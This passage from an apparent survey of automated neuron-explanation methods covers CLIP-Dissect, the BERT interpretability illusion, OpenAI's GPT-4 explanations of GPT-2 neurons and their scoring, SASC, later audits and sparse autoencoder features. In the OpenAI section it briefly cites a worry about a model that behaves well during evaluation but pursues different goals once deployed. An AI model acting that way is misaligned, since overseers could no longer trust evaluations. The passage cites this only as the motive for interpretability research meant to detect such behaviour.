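where $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image $x$, and $p(t)$ measures how well the word fits the other neurons in the layer. The weight $m_x$ falls from 0.998 for the neuron's top image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for the rest, so those images have no effect. The softening stops a single odd image from ruling out a good word. If CLIP gives the word a probability of only 0.0001 on the hundredth image, the image contributes about −3.5 to the sum, where an unsoftened rule would give −9.2.

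CLIP-Dissect labeled five layers of a ResNet-50 classifier in under 4 minutes. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than 4 hours. CLIP-Dissect's list of concepts is also easy to change, since users can add a concept by adding a line to a text file. Users can also replace CLIP with another model. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) applies the method to breast X-rays, using a model trained on mammography images and text.

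CLIP-Dissect went back to a fixed list, though a much longer one. It also lost the location information that Network Dissection had, because it averages a neuron's activation over the image. Oikarinen and Weng describe an early-layer neuron labeled "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another neuron whose response to white backgrounds the method missed entirely.

Hidden neurons had no known correct labels to compare against, so Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate how well each label fitted the neuron's ten top images. The labels averaged 3.57 out of 5. Labels drawn at random from the word list still averaged 2.61, so the raters were either lenient or careless. For the neurons with the clearest labels, they also looked beyond the top images. The labels fitted images in the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but many images sampled from the top 1% or 5% showed something only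 loosely related.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Researchers already had evidence from language models that top-activating examples could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron.

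In text from Quora, a question-and-answer website, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were descriptions of historical events that began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have reached a clear and confident explanation that the other two contradicted.

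Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets but only 14% of the random ones.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of language and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Second, sentences on similar topics lie close together within a region, so the ten furthest along any direction are often neighbors and share a topic for that reason alone. Third, people are good at finding patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

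If the second cause is right, randomly chosen directions should also look meaningful, and they did, with patterns in 82% of their sets. This agrees with the 2013 findings of Szegedy and colleagues in image networks. It is also compatible with the 2017 rotation experiment, which measured overlap with labeled concepts in a different kind of network. The BERT study examined the numbers a layer passes on (the $h$ of the transformer formula), so it is weaker evidence about the feed-forward neurons $a_j$ that researchers explained from 2023 on.

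Some of BERT's directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than expected by chance. They recommended testing any explanation on several datasets.

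### Agreement and prediction

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, but their main measure did not address it. The people who wrote the reference descriptions saw the same 15 images as MILAN, so if those images misrepresented the neuron, both sets of descriptions could be wrong in the same way and MILAN would still score well. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, note that ratings of top images measure only recall, as the crowd-worker figures of 2014 did.

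MILAN did much worse in later tests that used other inputs. Kopf and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from each description and checked whether the pictures activated the neuron more than ordinary photographs did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 across six networks, and CLIP-Dissect between 0.78 and 0.95. Part of the gap may come from the image generator, since a phrase like "white areas" is hard to draw.

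Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept over all 50,000 images in a validation set. For a late layer of ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.124 for Network Dissection and 0.092 for MILAN. The images were labeled for each concept by a model similar to CLIP, which may have helped CLIP-Dissect, although CLIP-Dissect also came second of five methods when people did the labeling. This bias is less likely to explain why MILAN scored below Network Dissection, which it had clearly beaten on agreement with people.

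## 2023: GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

On May 9, 2023, OpenAI released an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and helped score them. An explanation scored well if it could be used to predict the neuron's activations. Unlike MILAN, GPT-4 needed only a few worked examples in its prompt.

OpenAI presented the project as part of a plan to automate research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It hoped that explanations would improve as models did, without more human labor. The company wanted to eventually examine its largest models for safety problems before and after deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes OpenAI's main worry from the paper, a model that behaves well during evaluation but would pursue different goals once in use.

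### How GPT-4 wrote an explanation

Bills and colleagues ran a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Atkinson and Feucht say that the sample had 50,000 excerpts and that each neuron's explanation was based on the 20 with the highest activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, with five shown to GPT-4 per neuron. The team may have drawn those five from a pool of 20. They mostly showed GPT-4 text on which the neuron was very active, because random excerpts led to worse explanations.

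The prompt listed each token next to its activation. Bills and colleagues converted the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 was the highest value they had observed for that neuron and all negative values became 0. One worked example was a sentence about "the sense of togetherness in our town", in which "together" had the value 3, "ness" 7, "town" 1 and all other tokens 0. The explanation given for it was "phrases related to community". If fewer than 20% of the tokens had nonzero values, the prompt repeated those tokens in a separate list, which helped GPT-4 focus on them.

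Lee and colleagues later found that this format took 2,338 tokens per neuron on average, while a version with plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens took 959. The shorter prompt improved the explanations written by GPT-3.5, a weaker model, but made no significant difference to those written by GPT-4.

### The simulation score

To score an explanation, the team gave it to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token, again from 0 to 10. Bills and colleagues averaged the eleven possible numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator gave each, instead of taking its most likely answer. If the simulator gave 6 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 30% and 0 a probability of 20%, the simulated activation was 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.4.

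The simplest method ran the simulator once for every token. To speed this up, the team wrote "unknown" next to every token and read off the probabilities at all those positions in a single run. The worked examples in the prompt switched from "unknown" to real activation values at a random point, so the simulator treated a number as plausible at any position.

The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$ over all tokens $t$:

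$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here is a four-token example with invented numbers, for a neuron with the explanation "words about correctness".

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| correct | 8 | 6 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| fair | 0 | 2 |

Both columns have a mean of 2. The differences from the mean are −2, 6, −2, −2 for the real values and −2, 4, −2, 0 for the simulated ones. The products of each pair add up to 4 + 24 + 4 + 0 = 32. The squared differences add up to 48 and 24, so the score is 32/√(48 × 24) ≈ 0.94. The mistake on "fair" lowers the score by only about 0.06.

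Halving every simulated value would leave the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to match the pattern of the real values, not their scale. With the best rescaling, the simulated values account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the real ones, which is 64% for a score of 0.8 and about 2% for a score of 0.15.

The choice of text for scoring made a large difference. Most neurons are rarely very active, so a random sample of text may contain almost no strong activations to predict. A polysemantic neuron may also have no short explanation that covers everything it responds to. The team therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on both top-activating and random excerpts, with five of each according to Huang and colleagues. This score is usually higher, but it gives the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

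### Checks against GPT-2's output and against people

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the explanation captures the part of the neuron's behavior that matters to GPT-2. For this reason the team also developed an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs. In a shorter notation than the one Atkinson and Feucht use, the formula is

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D(p_{\text{sim}},\, p)}{D(p_{\text{mean}},\, p)}$$

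GPT-2's next-token probabilities are $p$ normally, $p_{\text{sim}}$ when the neuron takes its simulated values, and $p_{\text{mean}}$ when the neuron is fixed at its mean. $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over all positions and texts. If fixing the neuron at its mean changes the output by 0.010 and using simulated values changes it by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that the simulated values preserve the output no better than the mean does.

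The two scores rose together on average, and the team used correlation for most of the work because it took much less compute. But the ablation score was stricter. Explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.6 on top-and-random text and 0.3 on random text. On random text, then, even simulations that correlated this well left an average of 70% of the disruption caused by replacing the neuron with a constant. An explanation could also get a full ablation score without mentioning the neuron's effect, even if it read only "periods".

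Another worry was that, since GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator, an explanation could score well by conveying something to GPT-4 that a person would not understand. To check for this, contractors rated and ranked five explanations for the same neuron. They preferred those with higher scores, which is decent evidence against the worry. However, they saw the same excerpts and activations that the scoring procedure used, so it was hard for them to notice when an explanation was too broad.

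### Low scores for most neurons

Over 1,000 neurons had an explanation with a score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700, only 0.6% of the total. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to Explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, gives the average score as 0.15.

OpenAI called most of the best-explained neurons not very interesting, and Lee and colleagues found that the top 1,000 were mostly in the early layers. GPT-4 also found some subtler ones, including a neuron for similes and one for things done correctly or properly, whose explanation scored 0.42. It missed others. It described one neuron as responding to "general concepts, titles, and partial terms", with a score of 0.14, but a person who looked at the neuron concluded that it responds after a typing error. GPT-4 described another in terms of numbers, ordinal words and possessives, but that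 neuron responds where a pattern breaks.

Human explanations scored only slightly better, averaging 0.18, so better writing alone would probably not have raised the scores much. Either most neurons do not have a short explanation, or the simulator could not use the explanations well. The data give some support to both possibilities. Larger simulators predicted activations better, but even GPT-4 did not match people at the task. In 2026, a coauthor of the paper revisited what these low scores mean.

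In a study by Lee and colleagues, five of the researchers rated explanations of neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. Explanations that GPT-4 wrote using OpenAI's original prompt received an average rating of 4.37 out of 5. For neurons chosen by the same rule, explanations from that prompt had an average simulation score of 0.23. Some of this gap comes from the simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which they used because OpenAI's public interface did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities. The raters were also looking at top activations, where a vague or broad explanation can seem very good.

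Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, but fell sharply as the subject model grew. Within GPT-2 XL, they also fell from the early layers to the later ones. OpenAI suggested that the two declines are related, since larger models have more layers and the later ones may be harder to explain. The decline with model size was a problem for OpenAI's plan to examine its largest models, because the subject models would grow along with the explainers.

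### Revised explanations and better directions

The team found three ways to improve the scores. One was to train the subject model with a different activation function (the $f$ in the transformer formula), which made its neurons easier to explain. This is an option only for developers willing to change how they build a model.

The team also had GPT-4 revise its explanations. GPT-4 first suggested sentences that might be counterexamples, the team ran them through GPT-2, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation after seeing the activations. The National Taiwan University slides show a neuron with the initial explanation "all". New sentences containing "all" did not activate it strongly. This revealed an error that top-activating excerpts alone could not have shown, and GPT-4 changed the explanation to "not all".

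The third was to stop treating single neurons as the thing to explain. Leo Gao, one of the authors, looked for directions, or weighted mixtures of a layer's neurons, with better explanations than the neurons themselves. The search started from a random direction and alternated between two steps:

1. Get an explanation of the current direction from GPT-4, and simulate activations from it.
2. Hold the simulated activations fixed and adjust the direction so that its real activations correlate better with them.

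The second step works because the correlation is a smooth function of the direction's weights once the simulated values are fixed. The method alternates between fitting the explanation to the direction and fitting the direction to the explanation. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of the neurons scored below the directions' average.

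The superposition hypothesis would predict this result if concepts lie along directions that do not match the neurons. The evidence is weaker than the scores make it look, however, because the search adjusts thousands of weights specifically to raise the score, whereas nobody had optimized the neurons for it. The score also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the directions in its own computation. Still, the result strongly suggested that part of the problem was the choice of neurons as the unit to explain.

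### Stated limits and early reactions

OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the work. A short text may not be able to describe a complicated neuron, and some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for. The explanations covered what activates a neuron, but not its effects or the mechanism that produces its activations. Since they described only a correlation, even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on unusual text. The team ultimately wanted to explain whole circuits, in which many neurons work together, and to have models form and test hypotheses as a researcher would. The method also used a lot of compute, which led other groups to develop tests in 2024 that needed less.

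SiliconANGLE (2023) noted the low success rate on the day of the release, reporting that about 306,000 neurons still lacked a confident explanation. The programmer Simon Willison covered the paper on his link blog the same day. He found it fascinating and noted that the team had grouped similar explanations automatically and had GPT-4 name each group.

Commenters in *New OpenAI Paper*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, were divided. One was reassured that OpenAI was doing this kind of work at all, but expected little from the method itself. They suggested giving GPT-4 data-analysis tools and direct access to GPT-2's weights, which is close to what interpretability agents later did. But they worried that each neuron might need its own kind of analysis, which would leave no general procedure to give GPT-4. Another commenter asked why a concept should correspond to a single neuron. A third predicted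 that GPT-6 would be able to explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5, and someone replied that superposition might make such explanations impossible for any model.

The Decoder asked what reason researchers would have to trust a stronger model's explanations of a weaker one. Bills and colleagues hoped that smaller, trustworthy models could write the explanations, or that the work would at least teach researchers enough to design better audits.

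The release had a lasting influence partly because OpenAI published the code, the activations and a tool for browsing the neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper that adapted OpenAI's approach to sparse autoencoders, called it one of the most successful in the field. Outsiders could also use the published data to check the explanations, and Huang and colleagues did so within months.

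### SASC: testing an explanation on text written to fit it

In the same month as OpenAI's release, *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SASC ("summarize and score"), a method with a different kind of score. SASC applies to any "module", the paper's term for something that turns a text into a single number. Examples include a neuron whose activations are averaged over the text and a model that predicts how a small region of the human brain responds to language.

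SASC first runs short phrases through the module, usually three words long, and takes a random 30 of the 50 that produce the highest values. GPT-3 summarizes these phrases into five candidate explanations. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten unrelated ones. The score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

where $f$ is the module, Text⁺ and Text⁻ are the related and unrelated sentences, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the module's values on ordinary text. If related sentences average 3.0, unrelated ones average 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the score is 2. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

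Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 artificial modules, each built to respond to a known topic. It found the right topic for 88% of them, compared with 75% without the scoring step, so generating new text helped it choose between candidates. Atkinson and Feucht note that the phrases came from datasets related to the topics, which may have made the task easier. When the phrases for each module came from a randomly chosen dataset instead, accuracy fell to 67%. Some failures were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", but SASC explained a module for ungrammatical text as "language". Three-word phrases may be too short to show that a text is ungrammatical.

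SASC generated explanations for directions in BERT found by an earlier dictionary-learning method, a forerunner of sparse autoencoders. Its explanations scored higher than 31 human-written ones in 61% of cases, averaging 1.6 standard deviations against 1.0. The comparison favors SASC because the method selects its explanations by the same score.

SASC tends to detect explanations that are too broad but miss ones that are too narrow. For the earlier feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" will score low, because many of the sentences GPT-3 writes from it will not activate the feature. But "stop after don't" will score as high as the correct explanation, because every sentence will activate the feature. Simulation on top-activating text has roughly the opposite weakness, and EleutherAI describes it as biased toward recall.

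### The audit of the best explanations

In September 2023 Huang and colleagues published a test for both errors. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose explanations scored highest under OpenAI's method, at 0.8 or above.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the rest.

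Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations were therefore informative, but more than a third of the inputs that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation.

Some of GPT-4's explanations were natural generalizations from the examples it was given, but the neurons were more specific. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, explained as responding to the word "most" and comparison, was active in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist". A third, explained as responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

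Part of the low recall may come from a difference in definitions. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active at any value above zero, while GPT-4 was given values on a coarse scale where very weak activations appear as 0. A higher threshold might have raised recall, but it could only have lowered precision, because fewer of the inputs that fit an explanation would count as active.

### How a wrong explanation can get a perfect score

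It may seem odd that explanations with scores above 0.8 did so badly. Huang and colleagues showed that there is no contradiction, using their example of the "2000" neuron with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". On the five top-activating excerpts, the simulator predicts high activations on "2000" and is right. It makes a mistake only if "2001" appears, and that is most likely to happen in the five random excerpts. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

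$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the explanation gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. It would take about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one counterexample. But in the audit, about half of the sentences written to fit the explanation would contain "2001", so precision would be about 0.5.

A counterexample has little effect on the score even when it appears in the sample. Suppose ten excerpts of 64 tokens contain "2000" five times and "2001" once, and the neuron and the simulator each give either 0 or 10. If the simulator is wrong only on "2001", one token out of 640, the correlation is still about 0.91, and the explanation would remain among the top 0.6%. Scoring on more random text would not solve the problem by itself, because the correlation depends on how often an error occurs in the sample.

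The 300 explanations all had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and among them the correlation between OpenAI's score and the F1 score was −0.1. Researchers therefore could not use OpenAI's score to pick out the most accurate explanations from this top group. The score might still track accuracy over all neurons, because a range that narrow can hide a broader relationship.

### Causal tests of the same explanations

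In the audit, Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. They chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept they found tasks that GPT-2 XL solves perfectly, such as completing a sentence with the capital of a country or converting miles to kilometers. They then swapped some neurons' activations between two runs and recorded how often the answer changed to match the other run's.

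They compared three ways of choosing the neurons: by GPT-4's explanations and scores, at random, and by how well the neurons' measured activations separated the relevant tokens from other tokens in the test inputs. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did no better than random ones. They did beat random ones on numbers, but even there the neurons chosen by measured activation did far better.

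No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task. This is weak evidence against the explanations, since other neurons may carry the same information. The comparison with measured activations is more damaging because, in the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched a concept accounted for 80% of the effect, and the explanations did not identify them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the third method used activations on the test inputs themselves. It also covers only a handful of tasks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation might hold up on a task they did not try.

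Huang and colleagues doubted that English was a good medium for explanations and that individual neurons were the right thing to explain. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover pizza toppings, Italian food or both. Another explanation was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark fits. OpenAI's pipeline had no step for clarifying what an explanation meant. Huang and colleagues thought a programming language might be a better medium because its meaning is exact. They also argued that researchers should explain groups of neurons acting together, because the effects they measured came from hundreds of neurons at a time.

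## Late 2023 to mid-2024: from neurons to dictionary features

Many researchers took the low scores of GPT-2's neurons as a sign that neurons were the wrong thing to explain. Over the following year, several groups trained sparse autoencoders and argued that the features in the resulting dictionaries were easier to explain than neurons. Much of their evidence came from the simulation score, which OpenAI had designed to grade explanations and which these groups also used to grade dictionaries.

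### The case against the neuron

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* argued that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to a network's behavior. In its example, a single neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A better explainer would not help much with such a neuron, because no short description fits it well.

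One possible remedy was to train networks with monosemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic tried this by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, in some models only one. The neurons were still polysemantic, because training minimizes loss and a neuron that responds to several concepts can give a lower loss than a neuron that responds to one. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and the text contains one of four equally common concepts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for concept A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

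That left the option of training the network as usual and looking for better directions afterwards. In 2026 Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's neuron project, disputed the reasoning behind this approach, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition.

### Features against other directions

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied OpenAI's scoring method to sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mainly on the residual stream of two small Pythia models. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds its results to.

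"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" compared 150 features per layer with the residual stream's own axes, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). It used OpenAI's top-and-random score, but with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the simulator.

In the early layers, the features scored far higher than any alternative, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the features scored barely higher than the rest. Every method scored much lower on random text alone, but the features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

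The residual stream's own axes were no easier to explain than random directions. In the 2017 rotation experiment on image networks, by contrast, the original units matched human concepts far better than rotated ones. But the residual stream has no neurons, so the result is only weak evidence about neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had mixed success in the feed-forward layers, which do have neurons. Many features there scored higher than the neurons, but many others never activated.

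Individual scores were still modest. The first five features of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation that scored 0.57 mentioned the number 5 and, at weaker activations, personal names and some nouns, so a fairly high score did not guarantee that a feature stood for one thing.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran a causal test on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model must name the other person in the story. They swapped features between two runs with different names. They needed fewer swaps with SAE features than with PCA directions to make the model's predictions match the other run. However, the dictionaries lost information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

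### Towards Monosemanticity

Anthropic's paper followed in October 2023 and compared features directly with neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, then trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely, excluding 460 features that never or almost never activated.

"Towards Monosemanticity" first examined a few features whose concepts a program could recognize. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" in several places, where a second feature fires instead.

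For ordinary features, no such program was available, so one of the authors rated a sample by hand without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. The rubric had a maximum of 14 points:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the explanation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens that activate the item | 0–5 |
| Fit with the output tokens it makes more likely | 0–3 |
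| If some output tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size from those that did | 0–1 |
| How specific the explanation is | 0–3 |

The median feature scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. This comparison rests on one person's ratings of 162 features and neurons in a tiny model.

Bricken and colleagues divided each item's range of activation into 11 equal intervals, and the rater judged examples from each interval separately. They did this because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top-activating examples. For example, if a neuron reaches 10 on Korean text but only 6 on citations, its top examples will all be Korean.

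Their automated test used the same principle. Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, wrote an explanation from 49 short examples: ten from the top interval, 24 from the other intervals, five chosen at random, and ten that contained the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts. For a feature that fires on "the" in texts about machine learning, these last ten would be passages with "the" on other subjects. Claude then predicted activations on 60 new examples, 20 of which also had the strongest tokens in other contexts. If a feature fired on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" would do badly on those 20, whereas OpenAI's mix of top and random text would rarely have exposed the error.

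The score was the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the predicted and real activations. Features scored significantly higher than neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the feature or neuron makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than the activation scores, because the autoencoder had no access to the model's output during training.

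The advantage in activation scores depended on the choice of examples. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples by how common they are in ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores were less affected. Most features are active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so even rare false predictions can outnumber the true ones. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and its explanation wrongly predicts activation on one in 10,000, there are ten false predictions for every real activation, so a nearly correct explanation can have a precision of only about 9%.

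Dictionary size also affects how specific an explanation has to be. With 512 features, Anthropic's dictionary had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features it had three, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. One responded mainly to letters in base64 and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode readable text. "Base64 text" is therefore a good explanation of the feature in the smaller dictionary but too broad for each of the three in the larger one.

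### Scaling Monosemanticity

It was unclear whether these methods would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) tested them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using. It reported results for three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all trained on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. In the largest, 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

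The programs that recognized Arabic script could not recognize abstract concepts, so Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a feature's explanation fit passages on which the feature was active. The scale ran from 0, if the explanation was irrelevant, to 3, if it cleanly matched the activating text. Opus graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which were chosen because they were easy to interpret. Strong activations almost always matched the explanation, and weak ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, responds weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

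The group also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Explanations by Opus predicted activations significantly better for the features than for the neurons, and the features also scored higher on the 0-to-3 rubric. The features were not simply copies of neurons, since for 82% of those examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

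The rubric measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity, but in the terms Huang and colleagues used for explanations, it is recall. Opus graded only passages on which the feature was active, so the rubric would not detect explanations that are too broad, such as "the word stop".

To catch this, researchers have to check whether the feature is also active on other text that fits the explanation, a property Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity. They had no rigorous way to measure it at scale, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. They did confirm that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) later addressed the general problem of measuring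 sensitivity.

Their causal tests attracted more attention. These tests used steering, which fixes a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was set to ten times its highest observed value. Another feature, which the researchers interpreted as representing errors in code, fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same typo in an English sentence. Raising it made the model print an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. A third feature responds to functions that add numbers. Raising it made the model report 3 as the result of code that multiplies 1 by 2.

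These results are good evidence for the explanations. The researchers had based the explanations only on text where the features were active, and the steering experiments tested them in contexts where the features were normally inactive. But the researchers hand-picked the examples and gave no success rate for features in general. They also set the features to values far outside the normal range, and a feature might have a much weaker or different effect at ordinary strength.

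### Sixteen million features from GPT-4

In June 2024, OpenAI described its own dictionaries, including the one with 16 million features from GPT-4. It released the dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but only a tool for browsing the features of the GPT-4 one. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty on large activations with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. Only 7% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated. But when its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

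Gao and colleagues warned that OpenAI's own 2023 score depended too much on recall and so rewarded overly broad explanations. But measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was expensive. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token text would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

They therefore turned to Neuron to Graph, a 2023 method that doesn't need a language model as the explainer. It takes a passage that activates a feature and finds the shortest ending of that passage that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced without losing the activation. This produces short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can check on any amount of text. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. Such patterns can't express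 an idea like sarcasm, so a low score may only mean that the feature is abstract.

Because the patterns take little compute to run, Gao and colleagues could test a whole dictionary at once. They replaced every feature's activation with the value its patterns predicted, rebuilt the layer of GPT-2 small from those values, and measured how well the model still predicted text. Explanations that are too broad or too narrow both hurt the result, in proportion to how much the error affects the model's predictions. Larger dictionaries with fewer active features per token did best.

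The best dictionary depended on the measure. Letting more features be active on each token made the patterns worse, but it also narrowed each feature's effect on the output, up to a point. Gao and colleagues computed the simulation score for 400 random features in each of many GPT-2 dictionaries but found it hard to see any trend, so the score was little help in choosing among them. When they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, they found that many features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things.

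### One score for the explanation and the dictionary

By mid-2024 researchers expected an explanation to be specific and, ideally, to hold at weaker activations, as well as to predict the strongest ones, which had been enough a year earlier. No group had an efficient way to test all of this for explanations in plain English.

The score's purpose had changed too. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic way to tell whether they had found good features, and suggested automated interpretability as a strong contender for one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes automated scoring as a direct measure of whether features respond to single, coherent concepts, the goal of sparse autoencoders.

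Researchers then risk using one tool to judge both the explanation and the feature. A low score can mean that the feature is incoherent, that the explainer missed the pattern or that the scorer could not apply the explanation. Cunningham and colleagues had this problem in later layers, where they could not tell whether their autoencoders worked less well or the features were just harder for GPT-4 to explain, perhaps because many are best described by their effect on the output.

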